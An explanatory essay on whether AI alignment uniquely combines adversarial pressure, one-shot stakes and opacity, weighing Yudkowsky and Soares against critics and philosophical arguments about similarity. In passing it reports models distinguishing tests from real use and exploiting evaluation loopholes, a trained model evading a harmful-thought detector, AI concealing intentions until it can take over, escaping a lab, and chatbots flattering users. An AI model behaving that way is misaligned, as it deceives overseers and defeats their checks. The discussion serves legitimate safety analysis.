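# Is it trivial to say that AI alignment combines difficulties no other field has combined?

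## The claim and the objection

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, reliably and without catastrophe. The problem arises from how companies now make these systems. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line, and can usually find the faulty line when it misbehaves. Developers of modern AI choose a broad design, a body of data and a training procedure, run the procedure, and then have to find out what the resulting system does. It may do what they wanted, something close to it, or something that only looks right in the cases they checked.

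Some writers hold that aligning very capable AI systems is unlike any earlier engineering problem because it combines difficulties that other fields have faced one or two at a time. Critics answer that any hard field looks unique if described in enough detail. Much of the disagreement is about what would follow if the combination were new.

### What alignment means

Definitions of alignment differ mainly in whose intentions count and in how much besides outward behaviour has to match them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from research, industry and government, includes intended behaviour, goals and values in its definition, but notes that current work mostly concerns behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat alignment as a system's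 propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They leave open whether these humans are developers, users, a community or society at large.

That choice can matter a lot. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term "developer-aligned" for a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend, and notes that such a system may leave its users with less control. A shopping assistant that faithfully steers customers towards its maker's products would be an example. A system that behaves as intended in the laboratory but differently in a new setting is not developer-aligned, because it does not pursue its developers' intentions robustly.

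*A Cursed Problem*, a supplementary page for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a blunter definition for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any intellectual work. It describes the task as getting useful work out of such a system, reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Because the system must do useful work, building a machine that does nothing would not solve the problem.

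Alignment is different from control, which is the ability to adjust or halt what a system does. Enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, though researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a very capable one. The distinction matters for comparisons with other fields because many of the methods people would like to borrow are methods of control. For example, a reactor's containment building limits the damage from an accident, whatever its cause.

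### Three difficulties

The argument for alignment's novelty usually rests on some version of three properties.

Adversarial pressure is present when something capable, possibly the system itself, searches for ways round the checks placed on it. Rain falls on every tile of a roof alike, so a roof that has kept it out for ten winters will probably keep it out for an eleventh. A burglar looks for a way in, and an excellent lock on the front door doesn't help if the back door is open. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety against burglars than against rain, because the next burglar may try something new.

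In AI the pressure can come from people who want a system to do what its developers forbid. It can also come from the system. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they did a year earlier, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. One learns something from the answer, but nobody would rely on it. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.)

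A problem has one-shot stakes when the first serious failure cannot be undone, so nobody can learn from it and try again. A skydiver with a single parachute faces such stakes. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler takes a larger-scale example from the book's subject matter, a team landing a spacecraft on Mars. Until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere, its engineers have only approximated the conditions it will meet. The Mars Polar Lander mission, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seems to have ended in a crash because of something its engineers did not anticipate.

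Neither example quite meets the definition, though. The skydiver gets no second jump, but other skydivers can learn to pack their parachutes better, and engineers can study a lost lander before they build another. Whether a failure is "one-shot" depends on who is left to learn from it, and a failure with superintelligence would allegedly affect everyone. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another page Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for their book, draws this contrast with nuclear power, where people elsewhere can find out why a plant exploded and do better.

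A system is opaque when its builders cannot predict its behaviour by inspecting its internals or calculating from them. Amodei compares making an AI model to growing a plant. A gardener can roughly direct the plant's growth by choosing the species, watering it and putting up a trellis, but nobody can predict its exact shape or easily explain it afterwards. An AI model contains billions of numbers that together perform some intellectual task, but it is not obvious how they do so.

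Opacity comes in degrees, and research can reduce it. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million "features" (internal patterns that match concepts people can recognise) in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. The company aimed to have tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. If such tools are built and work on the most capable systems, those systems will be less opaque, and any argument that depends on opacity and the other two properties together will be weaker.

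### The combination and the reply

The claim is that aligning advanced AI combines adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity, and that no field has ever had to deal with all three together. Each is familiar on its own, and people have found ways to cope with it. Cryptographers expect clever attackers, but they can usually replace a broken cipher. The engineers of a Mars mission may get only one attempt, but they can calculate the craft's path, and no adversary is looking for flaws in their design. A gardener may not understand why a vine died, but can plant another. The claim mostly concerns systems more capable than present ones, since people have been able to make repairs and try again when present systems failed.

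Yudkowsky and Soares state the conclusion strongly, calling superintelligence an "extraordinarily novel" challenge that has no established playbook and to which historical analogies apply only in narrow ways. They base this on more than three properties, and other writers have published their own lists. They also grant that some of AI's peculiarities make the problem easier. Nobody can choose the physics of a nuclear reactor, but people who really understood what they were building could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding.

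Someone who raises the triviality objection can accept the whole description of alignment and still deny that it matters. Every hard field is unique under some list of properties. Heart surgeons, for instance, must work quickly to repair an organ the patient cannot live without, in a body that no one designed. So showing that alignment is unique under a list that fits it doesn't show how hard alignment is or what will work.

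### Three senses of "unprecedented"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unprecedented". It can mean that no earlier case is identical to AI alignment, that no earlier case on a stated list has all the named properties, or that no method that worked before works for it.

Suppose a town builds the first bridge over its river. The bridge is unprecedented only in the sense that no earlier one is identical, since none has stood on those banks and that bed of clay. The job is hard because the current is fast, the ground is soft, and barges have to pass underneath, but some existing bridges have faced all of these difficulties. The old methods also work here. The builders drive piles through the clay to firm ground and set the deck high enough for the barges.

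Large projects are very often like this. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, describes projects as specific to a place and context but rarely unique compared with projects worldwide. In *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2012) similarly observes that most major projects are new to the people carrying them out but use technology that others have tried elsewhere.

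Either of the two remaining senses can also hold without the other. Suppose the town's bridge must also carry a tramline and spare a colony of protected bats. Perhaps no earlier bridge has had to deal with a fast current, soft clay, barges, trams and bats. The combination is then new on the stated list, but the piles hold just as well as before, because the bats do not affect the clay. Conversely, twentieth-century seismologists saw many large earthquakes that were alike in most of the respects anyone thought to list, but they still had no reliable method for predicting the date of the next.

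Writers differ in which sense they need. Amodei calls our ignorance of how AI models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This claim concerns one property and compares AI only with other technologies. The restriction matters because he mentions economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain in a footnote as other things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They list differences between AI and nuclear weapons and conclude that there is no playbook, so they infer a lack of working methods from a new combination of properties. The bridge with the bats shows that this inference needs its own argument, though one may exist.

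### What hangs on it

The practical question is how far people working on AI can rely on methods and base rates from other fields.

One candidate method is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on it. They design to a precise specification, search systematically for hazards (for example, by working backwards from a possible accident to the faults that could cause it), and then add redundancy, physical containment and procedural barriers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI undermines nearly all the assumptions behind this approach. One reason is that, with greater scale or further training, a model can acquire capabilities that appear nowhere in its requirements, so engineers cannot find the resulting hazards by searching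 the specification.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws on nuclear precedents, finds that researchers concerned with domestic safety rules are, by contrast, quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks from nuclear power, aviation and medicines. This conflicts with the safety-case paper less than it seems to, because the regulatory researchers are often borrowing institutions, such as inspectorates with real powers and systems for reporting accidents, while that paper is about the technical argument that a particular system is safe. An inspectorate could work for AI even if the engineering analysis its inspectors usually ask for did not. The safety-case paper also criticizes the traditional logic as insufficient on its own, which leaves room for adapting it.

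Base rates raise a different problem. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. Flyvbjerg repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of students who estimate how long their thesis will take by thinking about the thesis. They usually guess far too low, and would do much better to average the times that ten or fifteen of last year's students took. This method works only if there was a class last year. Flyvbjerg concedes that comparable cases are harder to choose when a technology is unfamiliar, and that forecasts from precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.

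The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman AI "in a real sense unprecedented" but still collects reference classes into which it might loosely fit. If we treat AI as a newly intelligent species, the record of what happens to other species gives an average extinction rate of about 6.7%. If we group it with other things people have thought might wipe out humanity, such as asteroids and engineered plagues, the average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. His starting estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

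Freitas-Groff describes this as a rough exercise full of judgement calls, and the exact figures deserve little trust, but the width of the range is still informative. People who think AI belongs with past inventions or past scares have a number to start from, and would want strong evidence before moving far from it. Those who think nothing in the record resembles AI closely enough have to reason from how the systems work, without a track record to check their reasoning against.

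There are three competing views on this question. The first is that the combination of difficulties in alignment is both new and important, so success in other fields gives little assurance of success here. The second is that its uniqueness is trivial, because every field has some combination of properties that no other field has. The third is that a combination of difficulties matters only if it leaves no working method, and that finding this out requires checking the methods.

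## The case that alignment's difficulties form a new combination

The view that alignment's difficulties form a new and important combination owes most to Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2022 he posted "List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to kill everyone. MIRI later published a revised version. Yudkowsky has since restated much of the case in his 2025 book with Soares and a 2026 essay.

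### The first critical try

People usually solve hard problems by trial and error. In his list, Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a good deal this way from weak AI systems, which do no lasting harm when they fail. But at some level of ability, a misaligned system could kill everyone. He calls the first attempt to run a system at that level the "first critical try", which is his version of one-shot stakes.

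Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that had turned out to work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from machine learning. For decades, most researchers built neural networks around a complicated mathematical function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. A far simpler function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. Researchers could have used it all along, but it took decades for anyone to discover, test and popularize it. Yudkowsky worried that alignment researchers would face the critical try with the equivalent of the older function.

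The list also covers opacity and adversarial pressure, and one entry shows how they might make each other worse. Suppose developers build a detector for harmful thoughts and train a model until the detector stops flagging any. The training partly removes harmful thoughts and partly favours those the detector misses, so the detector becomes less reliable.

The list also includes a deadline. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to, so a careful developer could not just wait. He thought that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single critical try with unlimited time would threaten humanity by historical standards, though the combination was worse.

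Some of this is now dated. The list's example of an unreadable model is GPT-3, released in 2020, and its unqualified claim that nobody has any idea what goes on inside such models predates the work on features that Amodei described in 2025. The argument about the critical try does not depend on any particular model and is the part the book develops most.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

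Chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "A Cursed Problem", compares aligning a superintelligence with three kinds of engineering. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains the difficulty each illustrates. Faults in a space probe often show themselves only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction that feeds on itself can grow faster than the operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to hold in every odd case that an intelligent attacker might find, and with a superintelligence the attacker could be the system the engineers are trying to secure.

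The book illustrates opacity by contrasting AI with the three older fields, whose engineers at least had good theories of what they were building. Adler notes that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction will grow out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), uses real space probes to show that a good theory can give little assurance of success. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew all the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no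 test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

Adler's other example is the Viking 1 lander, whose mistakes engineers could correct by sending new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to spare its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive nothing more, including a repair. Adler argues that a scheme to catch a misaligned AI early and switch it off would similarly have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn, because he feels that some such scheme ought to make things safer, but he would not want to rely on one when the stakes are this high.

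In the same essay, Yudkowsky calls alignment historically unprecedented and says that many ordinary analogies fit it. One is that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, since he can work out which sum is worth stealing. Yudkowsky considers this part of the problem mundane, but he puts having to anticipate an alien mind much smarter than one's own on another level. So although he presents many difficulties together, much of the novelty seems to come from one of them, an adversary that outclasses its makers. Someone who doubts that AI will become such an adversary could accept the history of space probes and still reject the conclusion.

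### Ten contrasts with nuclear weapons

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. The sorting below is not theirs.

| Nuclear weapons... | Kind of fact | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| are not smarter than humanity | technical | adversarial pressure |
| do not copy themselves | technical | whether people can contain a failure |
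| do not improve themselves | technical | whether earlier tests still apply |
| would probably leave survivors after a war | stakes | whether anyone can try again |
| have no venture-backed companies enlarging the stockpile tenfold each year | social | time available |
| rest on well-understood science | technical | opacity |
| do not make their own plans | technical | adversarial pressure |
| are lethal if they go off, as people generally agree | social | whether people heed warnings |
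| are hard to reproduce, and no industry is working to rent out the means | both | time available and containment |
| frighten leaders and voters, who work to avoid their use | social | whether people heed warnings |

If every government took superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, and a single public laboratory worked on it without competitors, the purely social differences between alignment and other fields would disappear. The laboratory's engineers would have more time, but they would still be trying to align something smarter than themselves that they did not understand, and a serious enough failure would still be final. If instead the companies kept racing, but their engineers could calculate what a system would do before running it, the engineering problem would be much smaller, though a careless company might skip the calculation.

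The claim that alignment is a new kind of technical problem therefore needs only about half the list: superior intelligence, independent planning, poorly understood science and the lack of survivors, along with copying and self-improvement, which might make a failure hard to contain. Venture funding and public opinion support a different claim, that people will probably not solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe both claims, but a reader could accept either alone.

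Some of the technical entries on the list matter more than others. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI, fully expects an AI system to eventually escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage. Lee doubts that such a system could kill everyone, so on his view AI would copy itself, as the list says, but people would still be around to learn from the disaster.

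Ten contrasts between AI and bombs also can't by themselves show that the combination is new. That would require comparing AI with other candidates in the same way. Smallpox, for example, copied itself too, and for most of its history nobody understood it. It differs from AI in that it made no plans, but a comparison with bombs alone wouldn't show that.

Kraus objects that the list is just another analogy. He counters that nuclear weapons evolved from lethal explosives, while superintelligence has so far descended largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. This contrast is not very reassuring by itself, because a weak system would probably be fairly harmless whether or not its stronger successors were aligned. But he needed only one sentence to make it, which lends some support to the complaint that people choose such lists after the fact.

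Yudkowsky and Soares mention another peculiarity that could make alignment easier, besides the control that builders might one day have over an AI's thinking. AI could help with the research, whereas no nuclear reactor could suggest improvements to its own safety. They give this little weight because they think people have no good way to judge proposed solutions, so the assistant would already have to be very capable and very well aligned. Kraus considers AI assistance perhaps the most important reason for optimism. He finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be clever enough to have useful ideas while being aligned enough not to murder anyone.

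Besides counting properties, we can compare alignment with past problems by how much work they required. *How hard a problem is alignment?* makes this comparison in person-years, and argues that AI safety seems harder than steam engines but probably less hard than the Apollo programme. Its author guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work, but does not expect them to finish in time at the present rate. Alignment may therefore be a new kind of problem and still require no more work than people have managed before.

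### How much carries over

Reviewers disagree most sharply over the claim that we get only one try at alignment. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, argues that this claim depends on the hidden assumption that superintelligence will be so unlike existing systems that we can learn nothing from studying them. She thinks people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She notes that Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden jump, but she disagrees.

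In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the alignment researcher Max Harms (2025) replies with the example of an asteroid detected too late for a second deflection mission. Humanity would have one shot at deflecting it, however much engineers had learned from earlier spacecraft, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Whether the task resembles earlier ones is a separate question.

I think Harms is right about the logic, but his reply makes having a single try less important than the book's argument needs it to be. If earlier missions taught engineers nearly everything about deflecting asteroids, one shot might well be enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that each side in a war gets a single try, yet one side often wins. Another asks whether any threat of extinction would fail to count as one-shot. A third answers that an asteroid spotted early enough for two missions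 sets a time limit, while in a critical try the attempt itself is likely to prevent another. One-shot stakes are alarming mainly when we have reason to think that success on the earlier, safer problems won't carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares do give a reason, in a passage from their website that appears in the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob is fit to be dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, so he has never had the option of abusing his power unchecked. Likewise, an AI that cannot take over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could.

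An alignment researcher in the same discussion answers that there will be many Bobs. Companies will promote successive AI systems from intern to junior worker to manager, and each will act in the real world. For the book's story to come true, all of them would have to conceal their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher can imagine people explaining away a series of growing failures, but would describe that as having many shots and missing them all. Another commenter points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting does not by itself show that anything will break. Kraus complains that the book never makes clear why we should expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too powerful to stop.

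Neither side has settled how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems will hold for the first one that could take over. Evidence from recent models supports both sides. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to practise. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly tell tests from real use. This gives researchers some of that practice, but it also makes a good test result less informative than it used to be.

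### Companies, constitutions and economies

Reactors and probes have no aims of their own, but companies, governments and economies do, because they consist of people. People have long experience with such systems. A founder wants a company to make a certain product, and the drafters of a constitution want citizens to settle disputes peacefully. The people inside these systems respond to the rules and look for gaps in them, and firms lobby to change the regulations that restrain them. Seen this way, adversarial pressure is one of the oldest problems of government, so whatever is new about AI must be something else.

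Speed is an obvious candidate. An AI system could run out of control overnight, while a badly designed company seldom does, since it cannot act much faster than its staff can think. This is probably a difference of degree, though, because regulators already struggle with markets that move faster than they do.

Having to fix a goal permanently looks more distinctive. Founders revise their aims as they see results, and they need to, because almost any fixed target produces bad results if people pursue it hard enough. For example, a hospital that must shorten its waiting list can do so by turning patients away. A fast enough AI might leave no time for revision, but a company can also grow too fast for its founders to revise its aims. Developers can try to build AI systems whose goals they can adjust later, much as drafters of a constitution include a way to amend it.

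Races between developers add danger, but they are more a consequence of how fast AI is expected to improve than a separate difference. Developers have more reason to race when a small lead could soon become a large one.

Self-modification has a partial parallel in law. The United States could in principle use its procedure for amending the Constitution to amend that procedure. But a constitution takes effect only through people, and an amendment leaves their minds much as they were. An AI that rewrote itself, or designed its successor, might not preserve the values its developers gave it. This is a large difference, though part of it exists because people rarely try to alter their own minds.

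Building from scratch should give AI developers an advantage. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 could design offices and their powers, but not the people who would hold those offices. AI developers shape both the role and the mind that fills it. With present methods, they shape the mind only indirectly, through data and training, so their position is somewhere between an engineer's and the delegates'.

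The lack of shared concepts is the difficulty most likely to be different in kind from those in other fields. A shopkeeper who tells a new assistant to clear the shelves for cleaning doesn't have to add that the stock should be kept intact. Legislators and managers rely on the same kind of understanding. They can leave words like "harm" and "knowledge" vague because the people who apply them will mostly interpret them the same way. If an AI has different concepts from people, its developers may have to specify exactly what no founder or legislator ever had to spell out.

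It is debatable whether current systems are that foreign. In his list, Yudkowsky describes AI as utterly alien and doubts that its thoughts would translate into ours even if we could read them. Collier replies that the most capable models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and that their misbehaviour has so far had familiar motives. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back. Yudkowsky points out in his 2026 essay that a system can understand what people mean without caring about it. But if a system fills in the gaps in an instruction much as a sensible assistant would, its developers need less of the exactness that seemed to set AI apart from institutions.

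## The case that being unique means nothing

Aligning an AI system differs from running a reactor because a reactor makes no plans, and from drafting a constitution because the people who apply a constitution share the drafters' concepts. According to the triviality objection, we could find differences like these for any field, including beekeeping. If we can always find a list of properties that singles out a given field, then we learn nothing about alignment by finding one for it.

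### A recipe for uniqueness

The identity of indiscernibles is the principle, usually credited to Leibniz, that no two distinct things share all their properties. Philosophers disagree about whether it has exceptions. Max Black imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres, which seem to be two things even though they don't differ in any way. We could save the principle by counting "being this very sphere" as a property, but that would make it trivially true. Such cases don't matter much here, because fields like cryptography and heart surgery clearly differ.

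As long as fields differ from one another, we can find a combination of properties that makes any one of them unique. Given fifty fields, including beekeeping, we can list one way in which beekeeping differs from each of the others. Beekeepers work outdoors, unlike accountants, and their animals sting, unlike a shepherd's. If the other field has a property that beekeeping lacks, we can list its absence. Only beekeeping fits the whole list, which has at most forty-nine entries. In practice it would be much shorter, since working with stinging animals already rules out nearly every other field. We can make this list without knowing whether beekeeping is difficult.

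### Counting shared properties

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that counting properties can never show that one thing shares fewer properties with others than they share with one another. If he is right, counting can't show that alignment is unusually different from other fields in this sense. He counted extensional properties, treating each property as the class of things that have it, so redness is the class of red things. Any other class also counts as a property, however odd its membership.

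Suppose the universe contained only three things, alignment, bridge-building and cryptography. They would form seven classes with at least one member:

| Class | Alignment | Bridge-building | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | | |
| 2 | | in | |
| 3 | | | in |
| 4 | in | in | |
| 5 | in | | in |
| 6 | | in | in |
| 7 | in | in | in |

Alignment and bridge-building share two classes, the fourth and the seventh. Alignment and cryptography also share two (the fifth and seventh), as do bridge-building and cryptography (the sixth and seventh). For any two of the fields, each belongs to two classes that the other does not, and one class contains neither, so no pair is more alike than any other.

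The same is true of any number of things, n. To build a class that contains two of them, we include both and then decide whether to include each of the remaining n − 2. Every pair therefore shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes. With fifty fields, every pair shares about 281 trillion properties, if each class counts as a property. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) similarly argued that any two things are joint members of any number of sets, so we cannot define likeness by counting shared properties until we have settled what counts as a property.

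Counting the ways a field is unique doesn't help either. In the universe of three fields, alignment belongs to four classes, from which we can make fifteen lists of one or more classes. For ten of these lists, alignment is the only field in every class listed. These are the lists that include the first class or both the fourth and the fifth. But bridge-building and cryptography each have exactly ten such lists too.

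### The ugly duckling

Goodman's properties are arbitrary collections, but in 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result that begins with ordinary descriptions. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* states it in terms of predicates. A predicate, such as "is white", is what remains of a sentence when we take out a name. If some predicate is true of one thing but not another, then the number of possible predicates true of both things is the same whichever two things we choose. It also equals the number true only of the first and the number true only of the second. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that the ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

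For example, consider two properties, "faces an adversary" and "has one-shot stakes". Suppose, for simplicity, that cryptography has only the first, a Mars landing only the second, and alignment both. Alignment then seems closer to each of the others than they are to each other, since it shares one property with each and they share none.

We can use "and", "or" and "not" to build further predicates from "faces an adversary" and "has one-shot stakes". A field can have both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither. If we distinguish predicates only by which of these four cases they are true in, there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. Cryptography and the Mars landing share four: "has exactly one of the two", "has at least one", "does not have both", and the empty predicate "faces an adversary or doesn't". Alignment and cryptography also share four: "faces an adversary", "has at least one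 of the two", "faces an adversary if it has one-shot stakes", and the empty one. By this count, alignment is no closer to cryptography than the Mars landing is.

The difference between pairs disappeared because we treated "has exactly one of the two" as just as much a property as "faces an adversary". Goodman's count similarly depends on admitting every class. If we allow only some properties, the results differ from pair to pair again.

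Blumson separates the argument into the theorem and two assumptions: that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. Together they imply that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as a magpie, which he finds barely believable. He proposes weighting shared properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered weighting by importance but thought importance too changeable, since a pilot and a passenger will sort the same luggage differently. Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes Murphy and Medin's earlier conclusion that the real explanation lies in how people select the attributes to compare.

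These results show that anyone who claims that things are alike or unique has to first choose which properties to compare, and has to defend that choice. They don't show that everything really is equally alike.

### Short lists of sensible properties

The objection that being unique means nothing still applies even if we count only sensible properties. People who call alignment unprecedented don't want to count every class or every logical compound as a property. They mean ordinary properties that an engineer might worry about, such as adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity.

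Suppose there are fifty fields and twenty sensible properties that might each make a field difficult, and that each field has each property with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. An average field will have six of these properties, from which its practitioners can choose three in 20 ways. The chance that another given field has all three is 0.3³, or 0.027, so the chance that none of the other forty-nine fields has all three is 0.973⁴⁹, or about 0.26. The average field should therefore have about 20 × 0.26, or roughly five, sets of three difficulties that no other field combines, and its practitioners could truthfully cite any of them as unique to their field.

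A field is much less likely to turn out unique if someone has to name the three properties before knowing which fields have them. The field must then have all three, which has a chance of 0.027, and every other field must lack at least one, which brings the overall chance down to about 0.7%. The gap is due to choice after the fact, which means selecting the properties after seeing which ones single out the case. Someone who does this will probably find several lists that work.

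Even if someone names three difficulties in advance, exactly one field will combine all three about a third of the time, because any of the fifty fields could be the one. The result is surprising only if that field is the one the person had in mind.

The length of the list also matters:

| Properties on the list | Lists our field can make | Chance that no other field fits a given list | Expected lists unique to our field | Chance for a list named beforehand |
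|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.26 | 5.2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 10.1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.89 | 5.3 | 0.2% |

If an ordinary field had two properties that no other field combined, that would be worth remarking on. But most combinations of four or five of an ordinary field's properties are unique to it. Each difficulty a writer adds to the description of alignment may be another reason to worry, but it also makes the uniqueness of the whole list less impressive.

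These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has counted the fields or measured how often each property holds, and the assumption of independence is certainly false. If some difficulties tend to occur together, their combination is more common than calculated. For example, if one field in ten has a particular combination of three difficulties, the chance that none of the other forty-nine has it is about 0.6%, so it would be quite unusual for a field to be alone in having it.

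Some difficulties could also occur together less often than chance would predict. People may avoid irreversible projects that they don't understand, for example, so one-shot stakes would seldom come with opacity. If only one field in two hundred has the triple, a field that has it will be the only one about 78% of the time. Uniqueness would then be easy to achieve, but the reason for it would be interesting, because people might have had good reasons to avoid that combination. Similarities between whole fields would also matter. One branch of surgery has much the same difficulties as several closely related fields, so fewer triples should be unique to it than the calculation predicts.

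It is hard to say how far alignment's three properties were chosen after the fact. The people who named them already believed that alignment was exceptionally hard, and they had many candidates to choose from. But Yudkowsky included the single critical try mainly because it stops people from learning by trial and error, which would be a reason to include it even if a dozen other fields had the same problem. If he chose his difficulties this way, he need not have been looking for uniqueness, but then the uniqueness adds nothing to the reasons he already had.

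### The same quarrel about history

In *The Problem of Uniqueness in History* (1961), Carey Joynt and Nicholas Rescher grant that every event is unique as an individual. They argue that events stop being unique when people think about them, because thinking involves classifying and generalizing. A historian who calls something a revolution, for example, has already grouped it with other revolutions. Historians also need generalizations to explain anything, because explanation requires understanding how causes connect to effects.

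Joynt and Rescher still found history unique in a sense. Historians borrow established laws from other fields, but they also produce limited generalizations that apply only to a particular period. For instance, to invent an example, a rule about how craft guilds respond to competition may hold while guilds exist and be useless afterwards. Joynt and Rescher thought that these limits in time, rather than the description of facts in order, give history its unique character.

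Fetzer (1975), in *On the historical explanation of unique events*, describes a dispute between philosophers who say that we can explain any event as one of a certain kind and historians who object that it may be the only one of its kind. Each side tended to dismiss the other as "purely theoretical" or "merely methodological", and Fetzer suspected that more was involved than either had admitted. Both sides can be right about the same event. The French Revolution resembles the English and Russian ones enough to be called a revolution, but a historian usually wants to know why it took a different course.

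Saying that no other field is quite like alignment is no more informative than saying that no other event is quite like the French Revolution. A more useful claim would name a generalization that has worked well in other fields and explain why it fails for advanced AI. One example might be "a system that has passed many varied tests is probably safe," which may hold for bridges and medicines but not for systems that can tell when someone is testing them. A critic could examine and reject that claim without deciding whether alignment is unique.

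### Disanalogy on demand

*But AI is Different*, a post by AgentMa (May 2026), turns the objection into a complaint about how people argue. In each of its examples, one person gives a reason from experience to think that the risk from AI is overstated, and another replies that a sufficiently advanced AI would be different. When the first says that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the second replies that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power. To the point that humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimize for anything, the reply is that a more intelligent system would find things to optimize and ways to do it. To the point that shortages of computing power hold back AI's self-improvement, the reply is that a smarter system would get around them.

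AgentMa calls the premise that AI is different "self-sealing", because no observation seems able to count against it. Superintelligence lies outside any sample of past cases, and defenders of the premise can suppose that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle. Because nobody has specified the future system in any detail, they can also give it whatever difference from past cases their argument requires, which AgentMa calls "disanalogy on demand".

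In the calculation, the practitioners of the ordinary field could pick whichever three properties they liked after the fact, but only from the six that the field really had. Someone describing a machine that does not exist can also choose what properties it has.

*Against most AI risk analogies* makes a related complaint. Many people who worry about AI readily reject comparisons with a toaster or Google Maps, where the flaws are easy to find, but the comparison with human evolution is flawed too. It treats people in ancestral and modern environments as one trained system facing new inputs, when they are more like the products of two separate training runs.

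Using some precedents and rejecting others can be consistent. Yudkowsky cites the loss of space probes as a warning, but denies that success in other fields offers much reassurance about alignment. If alignment is harder than sending a probe to Mars, failed probes are good evidence that alignment could fail, while successful ones are much weaker evidence that it will succeed. This selective use of precedents becomes suspicious when the only reason for thinking alignment is harder is that only the unfavourable precedents were kept.

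AgentMa thinks the premise, rather than any fact, explains why well-informed people put the risk from AI anywhere between 1% and 50%. AgentMa adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

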